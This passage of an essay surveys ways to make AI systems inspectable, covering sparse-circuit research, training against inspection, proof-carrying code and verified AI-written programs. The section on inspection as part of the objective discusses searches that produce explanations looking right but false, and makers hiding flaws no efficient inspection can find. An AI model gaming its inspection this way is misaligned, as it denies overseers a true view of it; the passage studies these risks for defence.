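Cynthia Rudin recommends avoiding opaque models in the first place. Her list of rules for predicting arrests also came from a search, but that search considered only short lists of rules. She argues that an explanation written afterwards for an opaque model can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, the model would be unnecessary. Where each input already means something, as in criminal or medical records, a simple model is often just as accurate.

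Two objections follow from Flint's account of design. First, people understand an aircraft or an operating system through levels, each with its own story, and a model short enough to need no stories can't do a comparably complicated job. Second, a short set of rules can still be hard to understand. Massalin's four instructions for finding the sign of a number, for example, are hard to follow. A search can count the rules but can't measure how hard they are for a person to grasp.

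Neither objection applies to Rudin's own cases, where a few rules are enough and a reader can see what they mean. But they show why her approach doesn't extend to telling dogs from cats in photographs, where the inputs are pixels and nobody has found a short list of rules that works.

### Networks with most connections removed

A less strict requirement is that each part of a network have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed this requirement on language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

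They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of each model, or *circuit*, that could do each task. At the same level of performance, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones.

In one task, the model had to close a quoted string in Python with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a unit that retrieves information from earlier in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The model still did the task when the team froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but failed when they removed the circuit.

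Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The team predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Knowing the mechanism revealed a failure on inputs that nobody had tried, which is the first benefit of understanding that Flint's argument relies on.

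Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Explaining each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work. The same team acknowledges in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

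The circuits also remain connected to the rest of the model. The parts used for quotation marks have 41 connections, and only nine belong to the circuit. An inspector who understands those nine knows how the model closes quotations in the test examples, but not what the same parts do elsewhere.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead looked at single weights across all kinds of text. For each weight in a sample, a language model wrote up to 100 short descriptions of when the weight matters. The researchers kept the best one and tested it on new text. About 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a description that held up reliably, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary model. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% with sparse training and 1.5%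 without.

Sparse training therefore helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable short description. Describing when a weight matters also does not explain what it contributes.

Sparse models take a lot of compute to run, so Gao and colleagues tried training one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. These results are preliminary, and an inspector would also have to check that the bridges translate accurately.

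### When inspection becomes part of the objective

Flint described search as producing artifacts without regard to whether people can understand them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the training objective can include a method of inspection, so that the search favours networks that pass the inspection as well as perform the task. Mike Wu and colleagues had already tried something similar by penalising networks during training if only a large decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) could imitate them.

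The counter-argument is that a search rewarded for an appealing explanation may return a false one. Ladner and Althoff give the extreme example of a stand-in that shows the same harmless features whatever the input. Its interpretation would be perfectly stable under rewording but would reveal nothing about the model, and a search rewarded only for stable interpretations could return it.

The descriptions of single weights show a milder form of the problem in real data. In the ordinary model, 12% of weights had a description that fitted the text the language model wrote it from, but only 0.4% had one that passed the strict test on new text. As with the program patches, choosing the best of many candidates was enough to produce descriptions that looked right but weren't, without any intent to deceive.

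The risk depends on what the search rewards. A limit on the number of connections is fairly safe because a network can't satisfy it by only looking simple, but a network with few connections may still be hard to understand. A score from a human reader is much riskier, because the search can raise it by making the explanation more persuasive. Developers can also keep some inspection methods out of training and use them only on the finished network, though these methods lose value with reuse, as held-out tests do.

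The maker of a network may also hide flaws in it on purpose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these flaws cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

### Making the search return evidence

A recipient who can't rely on finding every flaw can ask the maker to prove that a certain kind of flaw is absent. George Necula proposed this for ordinary programs in 1997 and called it *proof-carrying code*. The recipient sets a rule, for example that a program may never read memory outside its own area. The maker sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof against the code it received. The recipient doesn't have to trust the maker or know how the program works.

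Taleghani and Atlee (2010) explain in *Search-Carrying Code* that the idea depends on proofs being faster and simpler to check than to find. They note that such proofs had mostly covered general rules like this one, because proving that a program does its particular job is much harder.

Their variant replaces the proof with a record of an exhaustive check. (The "search" in its name is this check, and has nothing to do with how anyone produced the program.) The maker's computer visits every state the program can reach, confirms that each one is acceptable, and records its route in a script. The recipient's computer then follows the script. A dishonest or faulty script can go wrong in three ways:

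- It includes a step that the program can't take. The recipient's computer finds no matching instruction and rejects the script.
- It leaves out a step. The computer notices that it is about to leave a state with some steps untried.
- It wrongly marks a new state as one already visited, which would hide everything reachable from that state. The computer detects this by comparing a short fingerprint of the state with the one it stored earlier.

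On nine Java programs, following the script while checking all of it was at most about 5% faster than redoing the whole job. A recipient who trusted the script could finish five to nine times as fast as the original check. Taleghani and Atlee shortened the full check by dividing the script among several processors, which still requires no trust in the maker.

AI systems can now write both programs and the evidence for them. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, May 2026) presents such a system from Collins Aerospace. The system turns written requirements into *contracts*, formal statements of what each component may assume and must guarantee, and then produces code. A verifier accepts the result or returns an error, which the system uses to try again.

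The team's example was the controller of an incubator for newborn babies. A general-purpose coding agent worked for more than 33 minutes without finishing one block of contracts. After the team added reusable rules for translating requirements, the system completed all the contract tasks, which comprised more than 40 contracts. In a second experiment, it repaired about 17 initial errors in the code, and the result passed every check in under 20 minutes. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often the system would succeed on others.

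*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 12,000 formal specifications. Language models had to write a program for each specification, along with whatever the verifier needed to accept it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a language whose verifier finds much of the proof by itself. Those models are now more than a year old, and the long formal proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 suggest that current models would do much better.

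A success rate of 27% would be alarming if people had to trust the system's output without checking it. Here, the 73% of attempts that fail mainly waste computing time, because every false proof contains at least one step that the rules don't allow, and a sound checker will reject that step however convincing the rest is. No comparable check is guaranteed to expose a false informal explanation, so it can persuade a reader who has tested it on only some examples.

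The same protection can apply to an explanation of a network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues use a program that takes an explanation, which need not be true, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The program uses the explanation to construct an idealised network, then calculates how far the real one could differ from it. An accurate explanation leads to a high guaranteed accuracy, while a false one can make the guarantee low or useless but never raises it above the network's true accuracy.

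This offers a way around the problem Flint conceded to Christiano, that a joint search for artifacts and stories can't distinguish faithful stories from unfaithful ones. The search could reward stories for the guarantees they support instead of how convincing they sound. A guarantee would hold even if parts of its story were wrong. For now, unexplained errors prevent such guarantees for large models. The method also needs a formal statement of the right answer for every input, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful reply.
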